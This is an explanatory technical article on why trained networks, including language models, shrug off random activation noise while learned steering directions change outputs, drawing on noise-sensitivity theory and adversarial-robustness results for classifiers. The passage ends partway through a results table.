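# Noise stability of deep networks: why random perturbations of activations rarely change outputs while learned directions do

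## Activations, directions and ways to measure an effect

Noise stability is the tendency of a trained neural network to give much the same output when random noise is added to its internal computation. Language models show this clearly, but a vector that researchers have computed from data or found by optimisation can change what a model writes even when a random vector of the same size changes little. Some researchers take this difference as a clue to how the network represents concepts.

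*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example using GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the prompt "I think you're", the unmodified model continued with "right. I'm just not sure how to get there" and went on to ideas for drawing beginners into programming. When the researchers added a vector of random numbers to the model's internal state partway through the computation, the model continued with "right. I'm just not sure how to make it work" and a remark about a changelog on GitHub. In another run, they subtracted the model's internal state for the word "Calm" from its state for the word "Anger" and added the difference. The model then produced an obscene insult and a rant about getting banned from Reddit.

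The random vector in the printed sample is as long as the original Anger–Calm vector, but the angry text came from that vector multiplied by ten. When Turner and colleagues scaled the random vector to the same tenfold length, the completions shifted noticeably but stayed about as coherent as the ordinary ones. The angry sample is also the most striking of three, and the same vector failed on another model, Llama-1-13B. Over dozens of prompts, the anger vector changed the model's next-word probabilities *less* than the random vector did, so this standard measure reverses the contrast that readers see in the text.

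### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists. An activation is the list at one layer for one token position. In GPT-2-XL, each activation has 1,600 entries, so it is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of 1,600 dimensions.

In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something and adds the result. Vu and Nguyen, in *Angular Steering*, write the update for one layer in two steps, here in simplified notation:

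h_mid = h + Attn(Norm(h and the activations at earlier positions))

h_next = h_mid + MLP(Norm(h_mid))

Attn is the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Every layer reads from and adds to the vector h, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts h into one score per token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

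Because each block adds its output to the activation, a vector inserted at layer 20 is still part of the sum at layer 40, along with whatever the layers in between added in response to it. The next section covers how much those layers shrink random noise relative to the rest of the signal. The Norm step rescales the activation to a standard length before each block processes it, so the blocks depend mainly on the activation's direction.

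### Direction and size

A perturbation changes an activation before the rest of the network runs. The plainest kind is addition:

a′ = a + R u

Here a is the original activation, u is a vector of length 1 giving the direction of the perturbation, and R is its size. The experimenter replaces a with a′, runs the remaining layers, and compares the result with that of the ordinary run.

R is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart real activations usually are. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Daniel Lee, 2024) reports that two real activations entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which have 768 dimensions, are 81.59 apart on average. An R of 10 is therefore a modest change, while an R of 80 moves the activation about as far as replacing it with one from an unrelated text would.

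Addition alters both the direction and the length of a. To separate the two, many experiments rotate a towards u by an angle θ and keep its length |a| fixed:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · |a| · u⊥

where u⊥ is the part of u perpendicular to a, rescaled to length 1. Rotation by θ moves the activation a distance of 2|a| sin(θ/2), so 20 degrees amounts to 35% of its length and 40 degrees to 68%. The conversion works the other way too. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as a turns the activation by 45 degrees, and adding one ten times as long turns it by 84. The Anger–Calm vector at tenfold strength is nearly ten times as long as the activations it joins, which makes it a remarkably violent intervention for one that leaves readable English. Vu and Nguyen argue for interventions that preserve length, and object that addition needs careful tuning.

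Studies also perturb different token positions, so the same angle in two papers may not be the same intervention. Turner and colleagues add their vectors at the start of the prompt, Lee perturbs every position, and most of the rotation experiments change only the last one.

### Random directions

Sampling each coordinate independently from the same zero-mean normal distribution and dividing the vector by its length gives an isotropic direction. All directions are then equally likely, including the many along which real activations hardly vary.

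A covariance-matched direction starts from the mean and covariance of a large sample of real activations: the experimenter draws two artificial activations from a normal distribution with those statistics and subtracts one from the other. The difference tends to lie where real activations vary most, though no actual text stands behind it. (An earlier recipe, from Stefan Heimersheim, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, subtracts the original activation from a single artificial one, and that choice affects the results, as the section on learned and random directions explains.)

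A random difference is the activation for one randomly chosen passage of text minus the activation for another. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) average 30 such differences to get one direction.

### Learned directions

A contrastive direction is the difference between the mean activations of two sets of prompts that differ in one concept. For gender, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim pair sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", using at least 30 pairs per concept, so that whatever the paired sentences share cancels out. A random difference built from 30 pairs is a close control because it is computed the same way but without a shared concept. Turner and colleagues use only one pair of prompts. When someone adds such a vector to change a model's behaviour, it is usually called a steering vector.

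An optimised direction is a vector adjusted step by step to maximise the difference between the perturbed run and the ordinary run at some later layer. MELBO, a method by Mack and Turner, finds such directions without labelled prompts. Because it optimises them to have large effects, the size of the effect alone doesn't count as a discovery about them.

The last kind of direction comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary model trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a column of the SAE's decoder matrix, and researchers can perturb activations along it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the 33 most active entries from a dictionary of about 16,000 for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google.

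Another useful comparison is with principal components, the directions along which a sample of activations varies most, in descending order of variance. Like learned directions, they come from data, but they aren't chosen to represent a concept or produce an effect. If they changed the output as much as a contrastive direction does, variance alone might explain why learned directions have a larger effect than random ones.

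### What counts as an effect

Let b be the activation at some later layer in the ordinary run, and b′ the activation at the same place in the perturbed run. The L2 distance between them, |b′ − b|, is the straight-line distance. Its scale varies considerably between inputs, so a raw value is hard to interpret. Relative error, |b′ − b| / |b|, partly corrects for this. Noise sensitivity, which the theory in the next section uses, is the average squared relative error under random noise. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between b and b′, so it does not depend on their lengths.

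Other measures look at the output. If the ordinary run gives token i the probability pᵢ and the perturbed run gives it qᵢ, the KL divergence is

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when the distributions agree, and it grows fastest when the perturbed model assigns very little probability to tokens to which the ordinary model assigned high probability. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) use it in the paper version of Lee's report.

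A perturbation can also change the generated text. Comparing completions is enough to detect a change in wording, but measuring a change in behaviour requires a score for the trait in question. Turner and colleagues used the share of completions that mention weddings, which was over 90% with their wedding vector at the best layer and about 2% without it. In the discussion under *Finding features in transformers*, a research update from March 2026, the score is the share of output tokens in Mandarin. It peaked at about 80% when the experimenters rotated activations of Qwen3-1.7B by about 20 degrees along an English-to-Mandarin direction.

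These measures can disagree badly, and an invented example shows why. Suppose the late activation has just two entries, b = (100, 0.1). The model chooses between "yes" and "no", the second entry is the log-odds of "yes", and the output ignores the first entry. Three perturbations upstream lead to three different values of b′:

| b′ | L2 distance | Relative error | KL divergence | Likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
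| (150, 0.1) | 50 | 50% | 0 | yes, as before |
| (100, −0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.005 | no |
| (100, 3) | 2.9 | 2.9% | 0.78 | yes, as before |

In the top row, the L2 distance is very large but the output does not change. In the middle row, the change is tiny by every numerical measure, but it reverses the answer of a model that always picks the likelier word. The bottom row has by far the largest KL divergence, but the answer stays the same.

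Measures of damage disagree in the same way in real networks. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares changes of direction with changes of length in Pythia, a family of open language models. At small displacements, changing the direction damaged next-token prediction up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length. On a test of subject-verb agreement, changing the length did more harm. The pattern did not carry over to other architectures, but it shows that in Pythia, which perturbation is more damaging depends on the measure. It also shows that the Norm step is not enough reason to treat length as irrelevant.

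We can summarise a curve of effect against perturbation size by how much the output changes at a fixed size, or by the size needed to reach a chosen threshold. Heimersheim's report uses the second method and gives the angle at which KL divergence passes 0.5. Lee averages over many inputs, which gives a steadier number but hides the shape of the individual curves, and he lists this among the limits of his results.

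### Features and superposition

Dunefsky and Cohan, in *Observable Propagation*, define linear features as directions in activation space that correspond to concepts "used by a given model in its computation". The last part of that definition is the demanding one. A feature, in the sense that matters here, is a variable the network computes and later uses, on the assumption that it takes the form of a direction. Under this assumption an activation is approximately a sum,

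a ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where c is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a feature's direction, and each fᵢ is the amount of that feature present. Most of the amounts are zero on any given text.

The sum may have many more terms than the space has dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, works because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. Two directions drawn uniformly at random in 1,600 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.025 in absolute value. If the cosines between feature directions are about that size, adding one unit of a feature also registers as roughly 0.025 units of each of thousands of others. This spurious signal is called interference, and a network that computes with superposed features has to keep it from building up.

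*Finding features in transformers* uses this picture to propose a test, which judges whether a direction is a feature by how strongly the model responds to it. A random direction should change very many features slightly, and there is reason for the network to suppress such small changes, while a feature's own direction concentrates the whole change in that feature. Turner and colleagues reason similarly when they take the success of their Love–Hate vector as evidence that models use feature-related information.

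Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also steer a model successfully, but they are more cautious about what this shows. They gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "The other day I met someone who". When they rotated its activation towards poverty, it wrote about a man too poor to buy food, and when they combined poverty with femininity, it wrote about a homeless woman. They add that interpretable steering does not by itself establish that a direction is a feature of the model. This caution seems right, at least as a starting point, because a perturbation can put the network into a state that no ordinary text produces, and a strong response there may be weak evidence of what the network does with ordinary text.

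## How trained layers shrink random noise

A strong response to a learned direction is notable only because random noise of the same size usually has little effect. The most detailed explanation for this small effect comes from older work on image classifiers. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) argue that training aligns each layer's weights with the activations that real images produce. The layer then amplifies those activations far more than it amplifies noise, so the noise becomes a smaller share of the total, though it may not shrink in absolute terms.

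### Noise sensitivity of a single layer

Take a layer that only multiplies its input x by a matrix M. Let η be a vector whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes its direction isotropic. Arora and colleagues define the noise sensitivity of M at x as

ψ(M, x) = E[ |M(x + |x|η) − Mx|² ] / |Mx|²

where E is the average over draws of η. For a matrix, this average has an exact value. The two Mx terms cancel, which leaves |x|² E|Mη|² / |Mx|². Each entry of Mη is one row of M multiplied by η. The entries of η are independent with mean 0, so the cross terms average to zero, and the expected square of that entry is the sum of the squared numbers in the row. Adding up the rows gives the sum of the squares of all the numbers in M, written ‖M‖_F². Therefore

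ψ(M, x) = ‖M‖_F² |x|² / |Mx|²

Every matrix M stretches its input by fixed factors, called singular values, along a set of perpendicular directions. The squares of the singular values sum to ‖M‖_F². Since |Mx| can't exceed the largest singular value times |x|, ψ is at least ‖M‖_F² divided by the square of the largest singular value. This ratio, the stable rank, is roughly the number of directions that M stretches about as much as the one it stretches most. A layer therefore has low noise sensitivity only if it stretches few directions strongly and x lies mostly along them.

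The definition has a trap in it. A vector of n standard normal draws has a length of about √n, so the noise |x|η is about √n times as long as the activation itself. In 1,000 dimensions it is 32 times as long, and a value of ψ that looks alarming may describe a layer that handles noise very well. For isotropic noise of a fixed relative size, with length ε|x|, the expected squared relative error after the layer is

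ε² ‖M‖_F² |x|² / (n |Mx|²)

Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020) scale their noise this way in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*. A matrix that stretches every direction equally is a useful reference point because the expression reduces to ε², so 10% noise in the input produces 10% noise in the output.

### A layer with two large singular values

Suppose M acts on 1,000 dimensions and has two singular values of 10 and 998 of 1. The activation x has length 1 and lies along the first of the two strongly stretched directions, so |Mx| is 10. Then ‖M‖_F² is 2 × 100 + 998 = 1,198, and ψ is 11.98. The table shows what happens to three perturbations, each 10% as long as x.

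| Direction of the perturbation | Length before | Length after | Share of the signal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.1 | 0.109 | 1.1% |
| Second strongly stretched direction | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| Any one of the other 998 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |

The random perturbation gets slightly longer, but it shrinks relative to the signal because the signal grows tenfold. Large singular values reduce the relative noise only when the activation lies largely along the directions they stretch. If x lay along one of the 998 weakly stretched directions instead, the same matrix would leave random noise at about 11% of the signal, slightly worse than before.

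The example shows a crude version of the contrast between random and learned directions. A perturbation along the second strongly stretched direction has about nine times the effect of random noise of equal size. High gain along that direction is enough to produce this difference, whether or not the direction carries a concept.

Stacking such layers helps less than one might expect. If a second layer stretches the same two directions by 10, the random noise falls from 1.1% to 0.46% of the signal. A third layer takes it only to 0.45%, and further layers hardly change it. What survives is the small part of the random vector that lay along the two favoured directions from the start, and every layer amplifies that part as much as it amplifies the signal. Later layers can remove more only if they favour different directions or respond nonlinearly. (The smallness of a random vector's overlap with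 any given direction is the subject of the next section.)

### Several layers with ReLUs

Real networks apply a nonlinear function between the matrices. In image classifiers of 2018, this was usually the ReLU, which replaces every negative entry of a vector with zero. Arora and colleagues extend the single-layer result to such networks using quantities they can measure on training images.

The *layer cushion* μ restates noise sensitivity for one weight matrix A. It is the largest number for which

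μ ‖A‖_F |φ(x)| ≤ |Aφ(x)|

holds for every training input, where φ is the ReLU and x is the vector that enters it. A large cushion is good, and 1/μ² is the noise sensitivity at the worst training input. The matrix in the example has a cushion of 0.29 at x.

Older analyses were far too pessimistic about networks with many layers. They multiplied the largest singular values of all the layers, which assumes that an error always points in the worst possible direction. Under that assumption, ten layers that each have a largest singular value of 10 would amplify an error ten billion times. The *interlayer cushion* avoids this multiplication by treating a stretch of layers as a single matrix. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and the layers with that on-off pattern amount to one matrix J, the Jacobian. The interlayer cushion applies the inequality above to J, so it measures how the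 layers together affect signal and noise.

J describes the layers exactly only while the noise switches no ReLU on or off. An entry switches when the noise has the opposite sign and is larger than the entry itself, so small, evenly spread noise switches few of them. *Interlayer smoothness*, ρ, limits the damage from those that do switch:

|M(x + η) − J(x + η)| ≤ |η| |x′| / (ρ |x|)

M is the true map through the layers, η is the added noise, and x′ is the ordinary activation after those layers. A higher ρ means the layers behave more like a fixed matrix. The proof needs ρ to be at least three times the number of layers, which is 57 for a 19-layer network. Arora and colleagues describe the measured value of 1/ρ as a small constant, which is a weaker condition. They suggest a different assumption that would remove the requirement.

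The argument could still fail if the ReLU removed most of the signal. *Activation contraction*, c, is the smallest number for which |φ(x)| ≥ |x|/c at every layer and for every training input, so a small c guarantees that each ReLU preserves a reasonable share of the signal's length. If a ReLU sets half the entries of an evenly spread vector to zero, the squared length halves and c is about 1.4.

### Experiments on trained and untrained classifiers

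Arora and colleagues ran their main test on VGG-19, a 19-layer classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 92.45% on held-out ones. In each run, they added Gaussian noise to the input of a single layer, with a length equal to 10% of the input's length. They then recorded the relative error in the activations at every layer above, and repeated this for different starting layers. The error fell rapidly as the noise moved up the network. This error measures distance between activations, so it does not directly show the effect on accuracy.

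Arora and colleagues also compared the trained network with a randomly initialised one. Training greatly increased the layer cushion, especially from the eighth layer upwards, where most of the parameters are. The other quantities stayed at reasonable values during training but did not improve as much. They therefore attribute most of the trained network's noise stability to the layer cushion, and treat the other quantities as conditions that preserve its benefit between layers.

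A separate calculation supports them on the role of training. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, give a formula for what a ReLU does to two correlated inputs. If X and Y are standard normal numbers with correlation r, then

E[ReLU(X) ReLU(Y)] = ( √(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r) ) / 2π

Two vectors of equal length that differ by 10% have a correlation of 0.995. The formula gives 0.4976 for them and 0.5 for identical vectors, so they differ by 9.9% after the ReLU. A wide random weight matrix leaves the relative difference about the same. Nineteen untrained layers of this kind would therefore reduce 10% noise only to about 8%, so nearly all of the suppression has to come from training.

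How much a network's layers shrink noise also depends on what the network learns. Arora and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet, a smaller classifier, one on the true CIFAR-10 labels and one on randomly shuffled labels. Both fitted their training data perfectly, but on held-out images the first reached 77.22% accuracy and the second 9.86%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The network trained on true labels had larger layer cushions and smaller activation contraction. Fitting the data was evidently not enough to produce the same alignment, though a comparison of two networks can't show that alignment causes good performance on new images.

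Jain and Ramaswamy (2021), in *Predicting the success of Gradient Descent for a particular Dataset-Architecture-Initialization (DAI)*, found a related pattern in small networks trained on artificial two-class data. One random starting point led to 85.74% validation accuracy after 200 passes through the data, and another to only 55.42% after 350. In the successful run, the singular values of the hidden-layer outputs became steadily more unequal, with a few large and many small, while in the failed run they changed much less. But Jain and Ramaswamy warn that some networks have extremely unequal singular values and still fail to learn. The formula for ψ gives a reason to expect such cases, since unequal singular values help only if the signal lies along the large ones.

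### What noise stability was meant to explain

Arora and colleagues wanted to know why networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data. If later layers suppress random errors, each weight matrix can be replaced by a rough approximation described by far fewer numbers, and a network with few effective parameters has less room to memorise its training set. Without constants and depth factors, their bound gives about 23,000 effective parameters for the twelfth layer of VGG-19, which has 2.36 million actual parameters. For the sixth layer it gives 3.5 million, nearly six times the actual number, so the bound offers no reduction for the early layers. It formally applies to the compressed network, not the original. Later tests of noise measures as predictors of performance on new data gave uneven results. Morwani and colleagues came fifth with one in a competition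 at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. Their measure, the logarithm of the normalised error averaged over layers and training examples, scored 6.51 overall on the final hidden tasks. This was higher than the other four measures they report there, but its scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.67 to 9.58. On the development tasks it scored 1.45, compared with 9.38 for a measure that combines the classifier's margin with its Jacobian.

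### Networks in which noise grows

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2017) shows that in networks with random weights, a perturbation at any layer grows exponentially with the number of remaining layers. This appears to conflict with the shrinking of noise in trained networks, but the result concerns the perturbation's absolute length. In a ReLU network, that length can grow without any change in the perturbation's size relative to the activations.

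Let σ² be the variance of the random weights multiplied by the width of the layer. A random matrix multiplies the squared length of any fixed vector by about σ², and the ReLU then removes about half of the result. With σ² = 8, each layer therefore doubles the length of a small perturbation. After ten layers the perturbation is about 1,000 times as long, but the activation has grown by the same factor. At σ² = 2 there is no growth, which fits an observation Raghu and colleagues call surprising, that a CIFAR-10 network with that setting showed no exponential growth before training. Bounded activation functions behave differently. Hard tanh limits every entry to between −1 and 1, so the activation can't keep growing, and a perturbation that grows becomes larger relative to it.

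Raghu and colleagues measured the length of a curved path between two real images as it passed through the layers. The path grew more in networks trained without batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of inputs. Each step along the path is a combination of the two images, so it changes the activation in directions that matter for telling them apart. A network that stretches only these directions would lengthen the path while suppressing isotropic noise, so this growth does not necessarily conflict with the noise reduction in VGG-19.

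Their accuracy test added noise to the weights. Noise of magnitude 0.25 in the first layer of a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same noise in the fifth layer lowered it by barely 0.02. This shows that early weights are sensitive to noise. Random noise in an early *activation* may disturb the network less, because changing the weights alters that layer's response to every input.

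Neural networks built from lasers or other analogue components have noise in their activations. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) simulated such hardware in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, using small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They added noise to one hidden layer at a time, either before or after each neuron's sigmoid function, which squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1. Noise added after the sigmoid reduced accuracy most when it was in the first hidden layer. Accuracy fell much less when the noise was added before the sigmoid, and the ranking of layers by sensitivity to noise could change.

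These networks tolerate moderate noise. With one hidden layer, accuracy hardly changed until the standard deviation of the added noise reached about 0.14, which is considerable for neurons with a range of 1. At a standard deviation of 1.4, accuracy fell from about 94% to 31.6%.

Maksimov and colleagues attribute the harm from early noise to the size of the later weights. They argue that each weight matrix multiplies the variance of the noise by more than 1, so early noise is amplified more times. But their figures suggest another factor. In their largest network, the matrices after the three hidden layers multiply the variance by about 8.9, 5.1 and 6.8, while each sigmoid divides it by at least 16 because its slope never exceeds 1/4. Noise spread independently over the neurons should therefore shrink from one hidden layer to the next, yet early noise still did the most harm. Direction is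 a plausible missing factor. After one weight matrix, more of the noise lies in the directions that matrix amplifies strongly, as the surviving noise did in the example with two large singular values.

Noise can also enter at every layer. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, found that this noise generally does not accumulate without limit. In a simplified version of their network with equal weights, each layer multiplies the variance of the incoming noise by the squared slope of the activation function and then adds new noise. If the slope is 0.9 and every layer adds the same variance v, the total variance levels off at v/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3v, as depth increases. They conclude that a slope below 1 stops the accumulation. In this simplified network, however, a slope below 1 also shrinks the differences between inputs.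 Their signal-to-noise ratio can hide that loss because it compares the noise with the average signal.

The studies therefore measure quite different things:

| Study | Network | Noise enters | Size of the noise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Trained, ReLU | Activations, at one layer | Share of activation length | Relative error falls in later layers |
| Raghu and colleagues, theory | Untrained | Input or one layer | Absolute | Absolute error grows with depth |
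| Raghu and colleagues, accuracy test | Trained | Weights of one layer | Absolute | Early noise does most harm |
| Semenova and colleagues | Trained and equal-weight, sigmoid | Every neuron | Absolute and proportional | Signal-to-noise ratio stays bounded |
| Maksimov and colleagues | Trained, sigmoid | Activations, at one layer | Absolute and proportional | Early noise usually does most harm |

Absolute size explains some of the disagreement, since a fixed amount of noise is a larger share of a short activation vector than of a long one. It doesn't explain all of it, because Maksimov and colleagues also found the first hidden layer most vulnerable when noise was proportional to each neuron's output. Width probably contributes too. A random vector typically has about 22% of its length along any given direction in a layer of 20 neurons, against 3% in 1,000 dimensions, so noise in a narrow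 layer is more likely to disturb the directions that affect the output. Consistent with this, their wider networks were more robust.

### Noise in transformers

The 2018 results concern image classifiers in which each layer replaces its input. A transformer layer instead adds to the residual stream, which by itself changes the relative size of any noise there. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) explains that repeated addition should make activations longer in later layers, although the usual penalty on large weights counteracts this. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the residual stream grows by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyses. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the average length in LLaMA-3.2-1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86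 at layer 31.

If noise entered at the first of these layers with 10% of the activation's length, and every later layer passed it on unchanged, by the last layer it would amount to 0.1% of the activation in LLaMA-3.2-1B, about 2.3% in GPT-2 small and Qwen3-8B-Base, and nearly 7% in Gemma-2-2B. The noise is diluted as the activation grows, which requires no mechanism for recognising or removing it. A falling curve of relative error in a transformer is therefore weaker evidence of suppression than it seems, and how much weaker depends heavily on the model.

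Some measurements show shrinkage that dilution can't explain. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) follows an injected steering vector through later layers. The cosine similarity between the perturbed and ordinary activations moved back towards 1, which dilution could explain. But the component of the difference along the injected vector also decayed exponentially. That component is an absolute length, which dilution doesn't change, so later layers must have added something in the opposite direction. Since the injected vector was a steering vector, this effect evidently isn't limited to random noise.

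The injected vector can still have an effect despite the decay. If a later layer reads the vector and writes its response in other directions, the component along the original vector can shrink while the response grows. *Detecting the Disturbance* also uses the decay to help explain why injections at late layers fail to change the output. This is hard to follow, because a vector injected late passes through fewer of the layers that would weaken it.

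Noise can also disrupt a network's output through attention. Haris and colleagues analyse attention with random weights and find that, in high dimensions, each position copies from one randomly chosen position. The output shifts in proportion to the noise unless the noise changes which position is chosen, in which case the new output is unrelated to the original. Their definition of noise stability differs from the 2018 definition: they add noise to all the input coordinates at once and average the product of the outputs with and without noise. Their theory also leaves out residual connections and normalisation, so it can't be used to predict how quickly noise fades in a complete transformer.

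Researchers also study very small perturbations, because computers introduce them by rounding numbers in every calculation. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that rounding errors in the early layers of language models either grow rapidly or vanish. A perturbation below a threshold that depends on the input has no effect on the output. Above that threshold, rounding errors dominate and outputs diverge, until perturbations are large enough that real changes to the input outweigh the rounding errors. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also finds signs of deterministic chaos in language models. These thresholds concern numerical precision and are separate from the activation plateaus that researchers find with much larger perturbations.

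*Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) derives upper bounds on rounding error in GPT-2 XL that grow extremely fast from layer to layer. These bounds resemble the older ones for image classifiers, which were products of singular values. Both kinds must allow for errors that repeatedly align with the most amplified directions, whereas an isotropic error has only a small part of its length in those directions.

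## Why a random direction misses what later layers read

In a space of thousands of dimensions, a direction chosen uniformly at random is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. This is true even before training, and it explains much of the difference between the effects of random and learned directions.

### The overlap of a random direction

Let u be an isotropic random unit vector in d dimensions, and let w be a fixed unit vector. Their overlap is the inner product u·w, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.

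If we rotate the coordinate axes so that w lies along the first one, the overlap is the first entry of u. Because u is equally likely to point in any direction, the squares of its d entries all have the same average. They add up to 1, so that average is 1/d. The typical overlap is the square root of this, 1/√d.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) gives d = 4,096 for the Llama and OLMo models it analyses, so the typical overlap is 1/√4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. A random perturbation of length 10 moves an activation about 0.16 along w, compared with 10 for a perturbation of the same length along w itself.

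A network has many directions that might matter, and a random vector could lie close to one of them by luck. The chance that the overlap with a given direction exceeds t/√d is at most e^(−t²/2). Among m fixed directions, the expected number above that level is at most m e^(−t²/2), which falls to 1 when t = √(2 ln m). The largest overlap is therefore about

√(2 ln m / d)

For m = 100,000 and d = 4,096 this gives √(23.03 / 4,096), or about 0.075. The formula slightly overstates the typical maximum, which is nearer 0.07. It doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular, which matters because 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions can't all be perpendicular to each other.

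The same formula applies when someone draws many random vectors and keeps the one closest to w, so the best overlap grows slowly with the number of draws. In 4,096 dimensions, doubling it from 0.075 to 0.15 would take at least 10²⁰ draws. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) finds the same slow growth in a search over random changes to a model's weights, where the best of N tries improves the result by a factor of √(log N). Combining random vectors works far better than choosing among them, because 1,000 of them span a subspace that contains a direction quite close to w.

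| Direction of the perturbation (d = 4,096) | Overlap with w |
|---|---|
| One isotropic direction | 0.016 |
| Best of 1,000 isotropic directions | 0.058 |
| Best of 100,000 isotropic directions | 0.075 |
| Best combination of 1,000 isotropic directions | 0.49 |
| w itself | 1 |

These figures compare vectors of equal length. If each entry of the noise instead has a fixed standard deviation σ, the vector gets longer as d grows and its component along w stays at about σ, so high dimension no longer protects the network from the noise. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* also finds a signal that does not depend on dimension, and uses it to explain how random search can work in a space of about a billion dimensions.

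### What reading an activation means

Attention blocks and MLPs both start by multiplying the activation by weight matrices. Each row w of such a matrix produces one number, the inner product w·a, and to say that a layer reads a direction means that it takes this product. Leaving out the Norm step for the moment, a perturbation of size R along u changes the number to

w·a′ = w·a + R (w·u)

The perturbation affects this number only through w·u. If u is perpendicular to w, the number stays the same however large R is.

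The length of a change therefore doesn't determine its effect on a readout. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this for changes measured late in a network. Two changes can have the same length and have grown by the same factor since they entered, but still shift a linear readout by different amounts because part of one points the opposite way. The proof shows only that this can happen. The paper separately tests whether it matters in real models by swapping the orientation of perturbations.

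Making a random vector 64 times as long does not make it match a push along w, because of the Norm step. Suppose the activation has length 100 and the push along w has length 10. A random vector needs a length of 640 to move the activation 10 along w, and the sum is then about 648 long. Norm rescales the sum to the standard length, which reduces the push and every original reading to about 15% of their former values. A random vector of this size will probably change the output a great deal, but mainly by swamping the original activation.

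### Random and worst-case noise in a classifier

Researchers first studied a similar gap in image classifiers. By 2016 several groups had shown that they could make a good classifier mislabel an image with an adversarial perturbation, a very small change chosen for that purpose. The same classifiers were fairly robust to random noise. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) explains how both can be true.

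The linear case needs only the overlap calculation. Suppose a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses between two labels by the sign of f, and suppose f(x) is positive for the image x. Adding r to the image changes f by w·r. The shortest r that brings f down to zero points directly against w, and its length is

r* = f(x) / |w|

This is the distance from the image to the boundary between the two labels. A step of length R in some other direction u changes f by R |w| cos θ, where θ is the angle between u and w. Stepping towards the boundary along u or −u, whichever leads there, the classifier changes its label when

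R = r* / |cos θ|

For a random u, |cos θ| is typically about 1/√d, so random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the predicted class. With more than two classes, the difference between two classes' weight vectors replaces w, and the worst-case perturbation is the shortest one that reaches the nearest boundary.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388 (Fawzi and colleagues round it to 400). The distance needed to cross the boundary varies a good deal between random directions. The median is about 1.5√d times r*, and one direction in twenty is so nearly parallel to the boundary that it needs more than 16√d times r*.

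Fawzi and colleagues also analyse an intermediate case, semi-random noise. They draw an m-dimensional subspace at random and look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. The projection of w onto such a subspace typically has √(m/d) of w's length, so the perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as the worst case. If m is 1% of d, it must be about 10 times as long. Mostly random noise can therefore still be dangerous if someone can choose its direction within a small random subspace.

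### Curved boundaries

The linear argument could fail because a neural network's boundaries are curved. A random step that reaches the boundary travels much farther than r*, nearly all of it sideways. Over a sideways distance R, a boundary with radius of curvature q bends by about R²/2q. Since R² = (d/m) r*², the bend is small compared with r* only if q is much larger than (d/2m) r*.

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues has a condition of this form. It requires q to be at least 5d/m times the distance to the boundary, r*, times a further constant of at least 1. Here q is the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side at its most sharply curved point. Only boundaries with classes close enough to matter have to meet the condition. When they do, the size of the semi-random perturbation is, with high probability, between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m) r*, apart from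 constants that are close to 1 when m is large.

This condition is demanding for a single random direction (m = 1). For a 224-by-224 image, q would have to be at least 750,000 times the distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices and found the condition plausible when m is about a thousandth of d. At that m, the requirement is about 150 times less strict, even before accounting for the further constant. The theorem therefore supports claims about random subspaces much more firmly than claims about single random directions.

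They then measured four image networks and divided the observed ratio by √(d/m), so that a result of 1 means the prediction was exact. These are the results for the smallest subspaces they tested, with m at one hundredth of d:

| Network and images | Approximate m | Observed ratio divided by √(d/m) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 8 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 31 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
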